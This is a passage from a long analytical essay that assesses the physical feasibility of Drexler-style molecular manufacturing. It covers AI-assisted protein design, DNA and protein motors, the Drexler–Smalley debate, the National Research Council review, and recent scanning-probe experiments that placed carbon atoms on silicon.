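Designing new proteins has become much easier too. In October 2026 Baker's institute and the chip company Nvidia released RFD4-Proteina, an AI model that works out a protein's sequence and structure together with the structures of the molecules it will interact with. According to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026), the model succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier models on computational benchmarks and generates candidates five to ten times faster. One doctoral student used it for a few days to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme that worked many times better than the student's previous best, which had taken months.

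A molecular machine is harder to design than a protein with one stable shape. It needs at least two shapes, a way to switch between them, and a supply of energy that drives the switching in a useful direction. Its parts also have to move in the right order. The 2025 thesis *De Novo Design of Light-Powered Protein Motor Domains* says that complete machines of this kind have long been too difficult for protein design, and simplifies the problem by designing only the part that turns energy into motion. The resulting proteins make large changes of shape and act as motors powered by light.

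Other groups have built different pieces. In 2022 Baker's laboratory reported designed protein axles and rotors. The Institute for Protein Design's *Rotory proteins designed from scratch* (2022) describes them as spinning assemblies about a billion times smaller than a poppy seed. They could turn, but the researchers left powered motion for later work. Rosetta Commons' *De-novo design of a random protein walker* (2025) describes six designed walkers with different numbers of feet, which bind and release a protein track. Walkers with more feet move faster, but they wander at random, backwards as readily as forwards, so they couldn't reliably deliver a load.

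*Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for directed motion, a motor called Tumbleweed made by joining proteins whose properties were already well known. Tumbleweed has three legs, each of which grips a particular site on a DNA track only when a particular small molecule is present in the surrounding fluid. By changing the molecules in a set order, the researchers made the motor take 16-nanometre steps in the direction they chose, on a timescale of seconds.

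This is an advance, because researchers had tried for years to build an artificial protein motor without success. But Tumbleweed is slow. Even at one step per second, it would take 100 times as long as kinesin to cover the same distance. The researchers also have to trigger every step by changing the fluid. In Technology Networks' *Lab-Built Protein Motor Mimics Motion of Cellular Machinery*, Heiner Linke, a physicist who helped lead the work, compares the motor to a one-year-old who can take a few steps while holding someone's hand. His team next wants to build a protein that walks by itself on chemical fuel.

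In his September 2026 interview with Ireland, Baker said that his field was "on the cusp" of designing proteins that consume fuel and do predefined work at the atomic scale. Few people are better placed to judge, and given how fast protein design has improved, the field may well succeed within a few years. But a fuelled walker would only match what cells already have. Drexler's route also requires protein machines that assemble parts from a different, stiffer material, and none of the designed motors does this.

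### DNA as an alternative

Drexler proposed that if protein design proved intractable, engineers could develop another chain molecule that coils predictably and build with that instead. DNA fits this description well. Its four bases pair according to simple rules, so a designer can predict which strands will stick together. In DNA origami, many short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape.

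DNA engineers can already build structures that move. *Dynamic DNA superstructures with emergent functions* (Duke, Sterling and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of work on making DNA structures move and combining them into larger ones. Purdue University's *Synthetic DNA structure demonstrates a jitterbug transformation* (2026) describes a moving structure with struts 28 nanometres long. Extra strands hold it in a closed shape with eight faces. When the researchers remove the strands, it springs open into a shape with 14 faces.

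Researchers have also made a DNA robot, shaped like the corner of a cube, that positions and folds flat DNA pieces into a matching corner. Two cycles reproduce the original, so the number of robots can grow exponentially. This robot is the closest of these machines to the self-copying assembler in the scenarios, but it needs large DNA tiles that people make and supply, and people drive each cycle with heat and light. An assembler in Drexler's sense would start from small molecules and make many products besides itself.

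Some groups use natural molecular machines instead of designing new ones. Institute of Science Tokyo's *The dynamic duo* (2026) reports on a material made with two such machines, both of which run on chemical fuel. DNA polymerase synthesised DNA networks, and kinesin assembled them into larger structures. The resulting material is a soft network in which individual molecules are not precisely placed.

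DNA is a poor material for the later stages of Drexler's plan. Like protein, it works in water and bends easily. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler puts the precision needed for building with reactive molecules at about 0.1 nanometres, and a DNA double helix is 2 nanometres wide. A DNA frame could still hold stiffer molecules closer to the right positions than they would get by chance. Designers also lack detailed databases of DNA's mechanical properties and simulations that accurately predict how a machine will move, according to a February 2026 review summarised in SciTechDaily's *DNA robots are coming*.

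### From one machine to a production system

A laboratory with a protein machine that could place reactive molecules in the right positions would still need to make huge numbers of these machines, keep them supplied, control what they build and discard defective products.

Nearly all current protein and DNA nanotechnology relies on self-assembly, in which the parts' own shapes determine how they join in solution. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) contrasts this with assembly from a central blueprint, as by a robot on an assembly line. Self-assembly is easiest when the design repeats the same few parts in symmetrical positions, and many designed protein structures are symmetrical cages and lattices. A machine with an arm, a tool and a controller has little symmetry, so its designer has to specify more distinct parts, each of which must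 bind only to its proper neighbours.

*Stochastic Yield Catastrophe in Delay-Facilitated Self-Assembly* (2026) examines another difficulty, a theoretical problem in which random fluctuations sharply reduce the number of finished structures. This can happen even when the structures assemble in compartments that would each give a high yield on their own. The risk is greatest when the target number of structures is small, as it would be for the first few copies of a complicated machine. Some assembly strategies avoid the problem, so it is not a fundamental limit.

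In his 1981 article, Drexler assumed that the system could inspect its work for errors. The final error rate is then roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the chance that the inspection misses one. If assembly goes wrong once in 100,000 steps and the inspection misses one mistake in 100,000, only one error in ten billion steps gets through. Cells do something similar when they copy DNA, and some reach about one error in 100 billion. But the first generation of machines would then have to include one that can examine parts and reject faulty ones.

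### Is design still the bottleneck?

Drexler credits AI with removing the obstacle of protein design, but he expects design to limit progress again at later stages. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says the next stage is engineering whole systems of proteins, and he expects the speed of progress from then on to depend on AI too.

If Drexler is right that design is the bottleneck, a superintelligence would have a large advantage, because design is mostly thinking. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI has shortened some design work from months to days, which fits his view. But the DNA engineers are short of measurements as well as designs, and design skill can't supply the missing measurements, though a better mind might need fewer of them.

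Industry's slow uptake of proteins is also a puzzle for this view. In a comment on *Drexler's nanotech software*, a post about open-source design software that Drexler helped to launch, one reader argues that the field needs an explanation of why protein engineering never took over industries outside biology, not better designs for advanced nanotechnology. The reader gives the example of hydrogen, which some enzymes can produce. People once expected industry to use engineered versions of these enzymes, but companies are instead building electrolysers that depend on the rare metal iridium.

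One possible explanation is that hardly anyone tried. According to *BBNs towards universal fabricators*, an interview with a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), investment in protein engineering has gone mainly into medicines and industrial catalysts, leaving the assembly of materials badly underexplored. ARIA is now funding such work through its £50 million *Universal Fabricators* programme, in which 11 teams are developing ways to use proteins as tools for assembling inorganic and composite materials. The intended products include optical fibres, selective membranes and magnetic crystals.

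These are materials rather than machines, but the programme is a fairly direct test of whether proteins can build with something stiffer than themselves. If the teams succeed, lack of effort will look like a good explanation for the slow progress so far. If proteins prove too fragile or too slow for industrial use, Drexler's route gets harder, because proteins would have to build the first of the tougher, faster second-generation machines.

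## Does physics allow machines that build with atomic precision?

Drexler's second-generation machines would have to be much stiffer than protein. Nobody has built any, so the argument that they could work rests mainly on calculation. Drexler made that argument first in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), and then in *Nanosystems*, a book based on the thesis.

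A machine that builds with atomic precision must hold a reactive molecule in the right place even though heat keeps everything moving. When it presses the molecule against the workpiece, the right reaction must occur almost every time. The machine must not overheat, and the unfinished product must keep its shape until the next piece arrives.

### Holding a molecule still

A molecular arm behaves much like a spring. Heat jostles the tip away from its target, and the arm's stiffness pulls it back. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the standard formula for this balance. Written for the typical position error, it is:

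σ = √(kT / kₛ)

Here σ is the typical error in one direction, T is the temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The arm's stiffness, kₛ, is the force needed to push the tip aside divided by the distance it moves.

Suppose the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by the stiffness and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Drexler asks for a precision of 0.1 nanometres, which is nearly five times the typical error. Because the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of missing by that much is roughly one in a million. At 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, the typical error falls to about 0.002 nanometres.

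| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Temperature | Typical error (nanometres) | Chance of an error above 0.1 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 K | 0.2 | 6 in 10 |
| 5 | 300 K | 0.03 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 300 K | 0.02 | 1 in a million |
| 27 | 300 K | 0.012 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 4 K | 0.002 | practically zero |

Less than tripling the stiffness cuts the error rate in the last column from one in a million to one in a million billion, which is why Drexler wants diamond-like materials. Diamond is several hundred times stiffer than a typical protein, so a protein arm of the same shape would wander about twenty times as far, much too far to choose between neighbouring atoms. Cells avoid this problem by using enzymes instead of long arms. An enzyme encloses its molecules in a close-fitting pocket, where they have little room to move.

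The arm in *Nanosystems* would be 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre is a modest requirement for an object like that, since the stretching stiffness of a single carbon–carbon bond is about 440 newtons per metre. Thermal jitter is the best understood part of the case, and it doesn't rule the machines out, even at room temperature.

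### Getting the right reaction

Drexler expects molecules to react in the right way if a machine puts them in the right place, though correct placement doesn't guarantee it. He explained why in a 2003 exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The machine would keep each molecule away from the wrong partners and hold it against the right one at the best angle. The two would then collide more than a trillion times per second until they reacted.

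An example accompanying the letters shows how a tool might add carbon to a workpiece. The tool moves a reactive carbon group towards a strained double bond on the workpiece, along a path with no energy barrier, until the group inserts into the bond. The carbon is now bonded to both the workpiece and the tool. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one part of its double bond to the carbon, and pulls away to break the rest.

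A wrong reaction usually has to get over a higher energy barrier than the right one, and its probability relative to the right one falls roughly as e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the difference between the barriers. Drexler calculated that his arm might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations. At room temperature, that error rate requires a difference of about 86 kilojoules per mole, a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Many pairs of reactions have barriers that differ by that much. But error rates are hard to predict, because a mistake of 6 kilojoules per mole in a calculated barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold, and routine calculations can easily be off by that much. A designer can allow for such mistakes by choosing reactions whose barriers differ by much more than the required amount, provided that enough such reactions exist.

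The first machines could be less reliable. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a minimal assembler, also from *Nanosystems*, that has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms and could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each operation placed one atom, about four out of five copies would be perfect. At one error in a million operations, each copy would have about 20 errors, and almost none would be perfect. The system would then need to find and replace bad parts, or have a design that worked despite them.

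### Friction and heat

Sliding parts lose energy to friction, but friction is very low between two stiff, smooth surfaces whose atoms are spaced differently, an effect known as superlubricity. The bumps on one surface don't line up with the bumps on the other, so the forces between them mostly cancel. The remaining drag grows with speed, so a designer can reduce it by running the machine more slowly.

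The reactions also give off heat, because forming strong bonds releases energy. A desktop factory that made a kilogram of diamond-like product per hour, placing one carbon atom at a time, would perform about 1.4 × 10²² operations per second. If each operation wasted the energy of one carbon–carbon bond, the factory would give off about 8 kilowatts of heat, as much as several electric heaters. Engineers can cool a machine like that, but it would need a good cooling system or reactions that waste less energy.

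Whether an assembler overheats depends partly on how fast its arm works. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Smalley assumed that an assembler would place a billion atoms per second. Drexler and colleagues replied that *Nanosystems* proposed a million per second, and that machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. A rough calculation supports them. If an uncooled arm of the size described above wasted one bond's worth of energy per operation, it would warm by about 7,000 degrees per millisecond at a billion operations per second. At a million, it would warm by 7 degrees per millisecond, so it would still need a constant path for heat to escape.

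### Keeping the surface in place

Inside a diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others. Atoms at a freshly cut surface are missing some of these neighbors, so they often shift or pair up to form new bonds. Surface scientists call this reconstruction. It could ruin a construction plan, because the next molecule would arrive at a surface the designer didn't intend.

Hydrogen atoms can cap the unused bonds on a diamond surface. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, pointed out in the comments on Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that hydrogen-capped diamond is one of the few surfaces that keep a regular pattern with no loose bonds, so he thought Drexler had chosen his material well. But a machine has to remove some of the hydrogen before it can add anything to the surface.

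Richard Jones, the physicist who writes Soft Machines, compares the basic steps of construction to a computer's machine code. As a page from the Foresight Institute quotes him, the procedure would go something like this:

1. Remove the cap from point A on the surface.
2. Pick up a building block from a reservoir.
3. Move it to point A.
4. Bond it there.
5. Put a cap back on if necessary.

Each step has to work on a real surface, where neighbouring atoms may also react. Moriarty argued about this with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that expected molecular manufacturing to arrive soon. Soft Machines published their 56-page correspondence.

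Part of it concerned a proposal by Freitas for making the first tools. A researcher would grow a tiny diamond pyramid around a tool molecule to serve as a handle. When critics questioned whether the pyramid would grow as planned, Phoenix replied in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* that a researcher could instead lower a broken microscope tip, with its bonds exposed, onto the tool molecule and pull it off the surface. He admitted that the bonds would form at random and the tool would be less stiff, but thought it would be good enough for experiments.

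They also disagreed about how much the chemistry matters. Phoenix argued that for many applications the choice of material is less important than being able to design at the nanoscale as engineers do, with parts that behave predictably. Moriarty replied that similar surface problems would occur in every material anyone proposed, and that the larger design is useless if the basic steps fail. Moriarty has the better argument here, because the basic steps have to produce those predictable parts. Phoenix's side can reasonably reply that if a structure can exist, it is unclear why molecular machines should be unable to make it. But that reply doesn't provide a sequence of steps for making the structure, and each intermediate stage has to be stable as well as the finished object.

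In his commentary on the exchange, Jones (Soft Machines) notes that much of the disagreement was over whether to define "mechanosynthesis" narrowly or broadly. Moriarty applied a demanding test, writing that fifteen years after IBM's researchers had arranged individual xenon atoms, nobody had demonstrated even one of the mechanosynthetic steps in *Nanosystems*. He also said that he saw no immediately obvious flaws in the book's physics.

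### What do ribosomes prove?

The most common argument for feasibility is that ribosomes already join small molecules in a programmed order in every living cell, so physics must allow programmable machines to build with molecules. Jones accepts this argument. Because ribosomes exist, any objection that would also rule them out must be wrong.

The argument shows that a molecular machine can assemble small molecules precisely at room temperature, with atoms jostling around it, but not that it can do this with many kinds of molecule. A ribosome repeats one reaction on about twenty kinds of amino acid and always produces a chain. Yudkowsky has called ribosomes "general assemblers" because they can make most other products of biology from digital instructions, and one critic answered that they do literally one thing. The critic is right that ribosomes only make chains. But some of those chains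 fold into enzymes that carry out the rest of the cell's chemistry, although no ribosome or enzyme makes anything like a diamond gear.

Ribosomes are also slow by Drexler's standards. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids per second, while *Nanosystems* describes a million or more operations per second. The case for fast, general production of stiff machines depends on the calculations about jitter, reactions, heat and surfaces. If those calculations are wrong, the existence of ribosomes doesn't show that such production is possible.

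### Smalley's fingers

Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, was the best-known scientist to call assemblers impossible. In his 2001 article he argued that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms near the reaction site, so an assembler would need a separate tiny arm to control each one. He saw two problems with this. The arms would be made of atoms too, so not enough of them would fit in a space about a nanometre across ("fat fingers"). And an atom would often stick to the arm carrying it, so the arm couldn't release it in the right place ("sticky fingers").

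Drexler answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. He wanted to position reactive molecules, whose atoms need no fingers to hold them because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one in place and attach the other to a single tool. He and his colleagues agreed that sticking is a problem in some reactions, but not all. The carbon-placing tool described above, for example, releases its carbon by twisting and pulling. Drexler also argued that the two problems can't be fundamental, because ribosomes build proteins without such fingers.

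This was a good answer to the original objection, and Smalley changed his argument in the letters that Baum introduced. He now agreed that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so can't make anything that is unstable there. Biology can't produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Smalley wrote that an assembler that works without water would need a kind of chemistry that has eluded people for centuries, and he asked Drexler to explain it.

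Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would replace water and random motion, and chemical groups fixed near the reaction site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent or catalyst. He also disputed the claim about water. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* reports his comment that Smalley's understanding of enzymes was 19 years out of date. Chemists had shown in 1984 that some enzymes function in organic solvents with almost no water. In a letter a year after that comment, included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water.

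A post on a futurist mailing list, *Smalley, Drexler and the monster in Lake Michigan*, counters that ribosomes don't work without water, even if some enzymes do. This weakens the comparison with biology but doesn't show that dry chemistry fails. Manufacturers already grow diamond and silicon crystals from hot gases without water, though they don't choose where each atom goes.

Smalley's best objection, in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions. Drexler had said that a designer who gets the wrong product should change the conditions or choose a different target. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the workable conditions and targets were anything but "a very, very short list".

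This is a much weaker claim than impossibility, and much harder to dismiss. A factory that could build anything would need a long list of reactions. But a ribosome needs only one, and a few dependable ways to add carbon and hydrogen to diamond might be enough to make gears, rods and bearings. The exchange of letters could not settle the matter. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on recent laboratory work, argues that experiments have begun to answer the debate's central question, which it identifies as whether physics and chemistry permit reliable mechanical control of reactions outside biology's watery environment.

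### Machines in warm water

In *Soft Machines*, Jones calls Drexler's *Nanosystems* a carefully written book that reflected the science of its time, and he doesn't claim that its designs violate any physical laws. He objects that many vital components remain "black boxes", with a function but no detailed mechanism. He also argues that the book's proponents underestimate how badly some features of the nanoscale will affect machinery, including Brownian motion (the constant random movement that heat causes) and the strong forces that make small surfaces stick together.

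Living cells work under these conditions, but very differently from a factory. In the essay on Kurzweil's forecasts, Jones (Soft Machines) explains that water at this scale is so viscous that inertia hardly matters. A bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. In cells, random motion and sticky surfaces drive self-assembly, and many protein machines work by changing shape as heat shakes them. None of this has a counterpart in ordinary mechanical engineering. Jones suspects that Drexler was right to treat biology as proof that molecular machines can exist, but drew the wrong lessons from it about how to design them.

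As evidence, Jones points to successes such as the synthetic molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016, and DNA nanotechnology, the field Ned Seeman founded. The particles that deliver messenger RNA in covid vaccines also assemble themselves on biological principles. Progress on Drexler's approach has been slow by comparison. In 2005 Jones identified six practical challenges for it, and two decades later he wrote that he didn't think people had made much progress on them.

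Drexler replies that a nanofactory would keep water out by holding its interior at vacuum. Every part would sit on a bearing or a conveyor, so nothing would drift, and stiffness would limit thermal motion, as the formula above shows. This is a fair answer for a factory, and Jones himself says the difficulties are worst for devices meant to work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a very cold, very high vacuum. It is much less satisfactory for the nanobots in Singularity scenarios, because a machine that travels through the bloodstream or copies itself in the open air has to let in raw material while keeping out water, oxygen and everything else that would react with its exposed tools.

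Jones also distinguishes what physics permits from what makes sense to build. Even if diamond-like machines are possible, they will have to compete with whatever technology exists decades from now, and he doesn't expect them to succeed. He has been right about timing so far. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had thought a working fabricator plausible within a decade, and more than two decades later no one has built one.

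### Would covalently bonded machines outdo proteins?

Yudkowsky argues that machines far better than biology must be possible because biology uses weak materials. He has written several times over some fifteen years that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, which he often compares to static cling. He says strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, could hold them together instead. He now tends to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria rather than "diamondoid" ones, because many readers associate "diamondoid" with chemistry that nobody has yet demonstrated.

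A physicist who simulates crystals objected that this is false. Covalent bonds join a protein's chain from end to end. Hydrogen bonds, which are weaker than covalent bonds but usually stronger than van der Waals forces, then hold sections of the chain together, and some proteins also have covalent links between distant parts of the chain. By the physicist's rough count, 90 percent of the bonds in a typical folded sheet are covalent. Ordinary bacteria are therefore already covalently bonded.

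Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so steel beams fastened together with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. A covalent bond takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond and 4 or less for a van der Waals contact, and flesh tears where the bonds are weak. He admitted that this doesn't explain the weakness of bone, since its mineral crystals have strong bonds too, and attributed that weakness mostly to irregularities and fault lines.

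The critic is right about the chemistry, and Yudkowsky's wording is misleading if taken literally. Yudkowsky's underlying point is also right: a material with dense, strong bonds in every direction can be much harder and more heat-resistant than protein. But "stronger" covers several properties, and ordinary diamond is brittle. Its toughness, or resistance to cracking, is about 2 MPa·√m, while bone's is 2 to 4 and can rise to as much as 20 as a crack spreads and changes direction. Specially structured diamond has reached 26. Another physicist in the discussion guessed that an ideal carbon composite would outperform the best biological materials by less than a factor of ten, far less than the ratio of the bond energies.

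Weak bonds are also useful. An enzyme holds its molecules loosely, helps them react, and releases them. A tool that grips with a covalent bond has to break that bond every time it puts something down, which the critic compares to laying bricks in gloves covered with superglue. This is a milder form of Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. Drexler's twisting tool is one possible solution, but each new tool needs its own.

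For building with atomic precision, stiffness matters more than strength because it controls the position error. Dense covalent bonding provides this stiffness, but a diamond-like machine would not necessarily be better than a protein at everything a protein does.

### The National Research Council's review

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing. The study committee held a workshop in 2005 and decided to consider Drexler's proposals too. The National Research Council published the committee's findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

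The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. It saw a basic limit for very complex objects, because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. The chance of a serious error grows with the number of parts, until hardly any product comes out right. Factories and cells deal with this by sorting parts, removing bad ones and restricting how the pieces can move.

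The committee was cautious about machines that place molecules mechanically. Experiments with scanning probes, microscopes whose sharp tips can move single atoms, had shown that some site-specific reactions work. To make large objects this way, a system would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee acknowledged that Drexler had given technical arguments for all three, based on accepted scientific knowledge. But it found the arguments hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within about 40 years of Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator.

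The committee couldn't reliably predict the range of reactions that such manufacturing systems could eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It therefore couldn't say with confidence how complex or how perfect the products might become. It also couldn't say which lines of research would lead to systems much better than biology. The committee pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built without showing how to build it.

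Drexler regards the review as a success. *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, a repost of his 2024 essay, describes the recommendations as favourable and as contrary to the federal science politics of the time. That reading is generous but not absurd. After prominent scientists had called the idea impossible for years, an official committee examined it and reported no violation of physical law. But the committee didn't endorse the performance figures in *Nanosystems*, on which the Singularity scenarios depend heavily.

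Some of the idea's strongest supporters take a similar view of the remaining work. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* opens by saying that a great many technical challenges must be overcome before anyone can demonstrate that molecular manufacturing is feasible. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. Twenty years later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment of this kind in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They used a scanning probe microscope to build carbon structures on silicon.

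## How far has atom-by-atom construction got in the laboratory?

Cowie's team used a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope. Physicists have used these instruments to see single atoms since the 1980s and to move them since about 1990. For most of that time, pushing atoms around on a surface was much easier than bonding them into a structure. The experiments closest to Drexler's mechanosynthesis date from 2025 and 2026, and most come from one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa.

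### Seeing and moving single atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp metal tip that hovers less than a nanometre above a surface. A voltage between them makes electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres. As the tip scans, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant, and the record of its height becomes the picture. Because the current falls so steeply with distance, nearly all of it flows through whichever atom of the tip sticks out furthest, so even a ragged tip can show single atoms. A related instrument, the atomic force microscope, measures the force between tip and surface instead.

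The same tip can move atoms. IBM physicists spelled out their company's logo by dragging xenon atoms across nickel, to which xenon clings only weakly. Researchers soon learned to break strong bonds too, using electrons from the tip to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, in which researchers let in a gas whose molecules bond only at the bare spots. They have used this method to make transistors that work through a single atom. But the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and precise placement works for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

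Transferring an atom between the tip and the surface is harder than sliding it sideways because touching the surface is likely to change the tip, according to *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review from Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham. Microscopists deliberately press bad tips into the surface to reshape them. After a tip touches the surface to drop off an atom, the next attempt is therefore likely to start with a differently shaped tip.

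Some groups got round this. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped tin atoms in a surface for silicon atoms from the microscope's tip, but the method works only because those two elements happen to be well matched. In 2017 two groups put single hydrogen atoms back onto bare spots on silicon, which Moriarty's group had tried and failed to do.

The Nottingham review also reports new results with copper. The researchers loaded a tip by pushing it into a copper surface, then pressed it down beside a copper atom already in place. Adding atoms from above produced a compact triangle of three atoms, whereas sliding a third atom up to a pair always produced a straight line. They have tentative evidence that a fourth atom can sit on top of the triangle. The tip rarely delivered one atom at a time reliably, and a clump often came off after the first atom.

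### An inverted microscope

CBN dealt with the unpredictable tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface. In the inverted microscope that Barrera and colleagues introduced in December 2025, the probe is a piece of silicon crystal with a flat end, and the sharp points are molecules on the sample. To make a probe, the researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heat it to 1,200 °C, which cleans the top and leaves a flat terrace tens of nanometres across. As this terrace passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the tip and produces an image of the probe.

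The end of the probe is the workpiece, or "build site". Many molecules can reach the same spot on it in turn, so the researchers can use one for a reaction and the next to inspect the result.

Each molecule has a rigid cage made mostly of carbon, with a germanium atom at the top. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon sample. The head, a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom, sticks up from the germanium. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and leaves a very reactive carbon end. Some molecules land upside down, but they produce fainter images, so the researchers can avoid them.

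The team first used this tool to remove hydrogen. They lined up an uncapped molecule with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero and brought the two together. The molecule took the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. According to their calculations, this can happen at 4 K, where there is almost no heat to drive a reaction, because closing the gap lowers the energy barrier from about 1.2 electronvolts to zero. The hydrogen then drops into a state about 2 electronvolts lower.

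### Placing carbon

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, are among the authors of the CBN papers. The two had long wanted to add carbon as well as remove hydrogen. In May 2026 Cowie and colleagues reported that the inverted microscope could do it, with this sequence:

1. Cover the build site with hydrogen, then use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of the trough between two rows of silicon atoms.
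2. Remove the iodine cap from a molecule, well away from the build site.
3. Line up the molecule's carbon end with the middle of the two bare silicon atoms, and set the voltage to zero.
4. Move the probe towards the molecule and back again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and taking an image after each attempt.
5. When the image changes, move the probe to a fresh molecule and inspect the build site.

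The microscope shows only the states before and after the reaction. In the team's simulations, the carbon end first bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms. As the probe pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the probe. The pair then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, forming a bridge across the trough.

The procedure is close to the machine code that Richard Jones described, except that each molecule carries its own building block, so none has to be fetched from a reservoir. It also largely answers Moriarty's complaint that nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step from *Nanosystems*. Researchers have now demonstrated several such steps, though on cold silicon rather than diamond at room temperature.

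Smalley had worried that a tool would not release its atom. The calculations did not rule this out. They put the carbon–germanium bond at 5.200 electronvolts and the carbon–silicon bond at 5.139, so if the weaker bond always broke first, the carbon would have stayed on the tool. In the experiments, it nearly always stayed on the probe. That was good for CBN, but it also shows that calculations cannot reliably predict which of two outcomes will occur when their energies are so close.

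The team repeated the sequence nine times to lay out 18 carbon atoms in an X. They also added a second carbon pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported on silicon before. The table gives the results for a four-step sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
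| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In nine of the 24 failures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site. Eleven others left one-off features that the researchers couldn't explain. A wrong product also appeared repeatedly in the last step, probably because the new carbon had bonded to the neighbouring finished chain. This kind of mistake could become more common as structures get more crowded, although 32 attempts are too few to be sure the last step is worse than the others.

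The microscope doesn't identify elements, so the team inferred what they had made by matching the images to simulations and tracking how the tool's appearance changed when it lost its carbon. Another CBN experiment provides a cross-check. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) used electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene, a gas molecule with two carbon atoms, and got the same bridge-shaped feature. The identification of the four-carbon chain is less secure because its simulated image contains a detail missing from the real one. The team attributes this difference to limited resolution.

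### Bare silicon and a better tool

The hydrogen covering matters a great deal. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a CBN paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (June 2026), describes using the same tool on silicon without hydrogen, where every surface atom can react. The tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54 percent), and the pair could settle in any of three arrangements. In many of the other attempts, the tool pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers could aim for a particular structure over only about five steps, which is consistent with the 54 percent success rate, since five successes in a row would happen about one time in 22.

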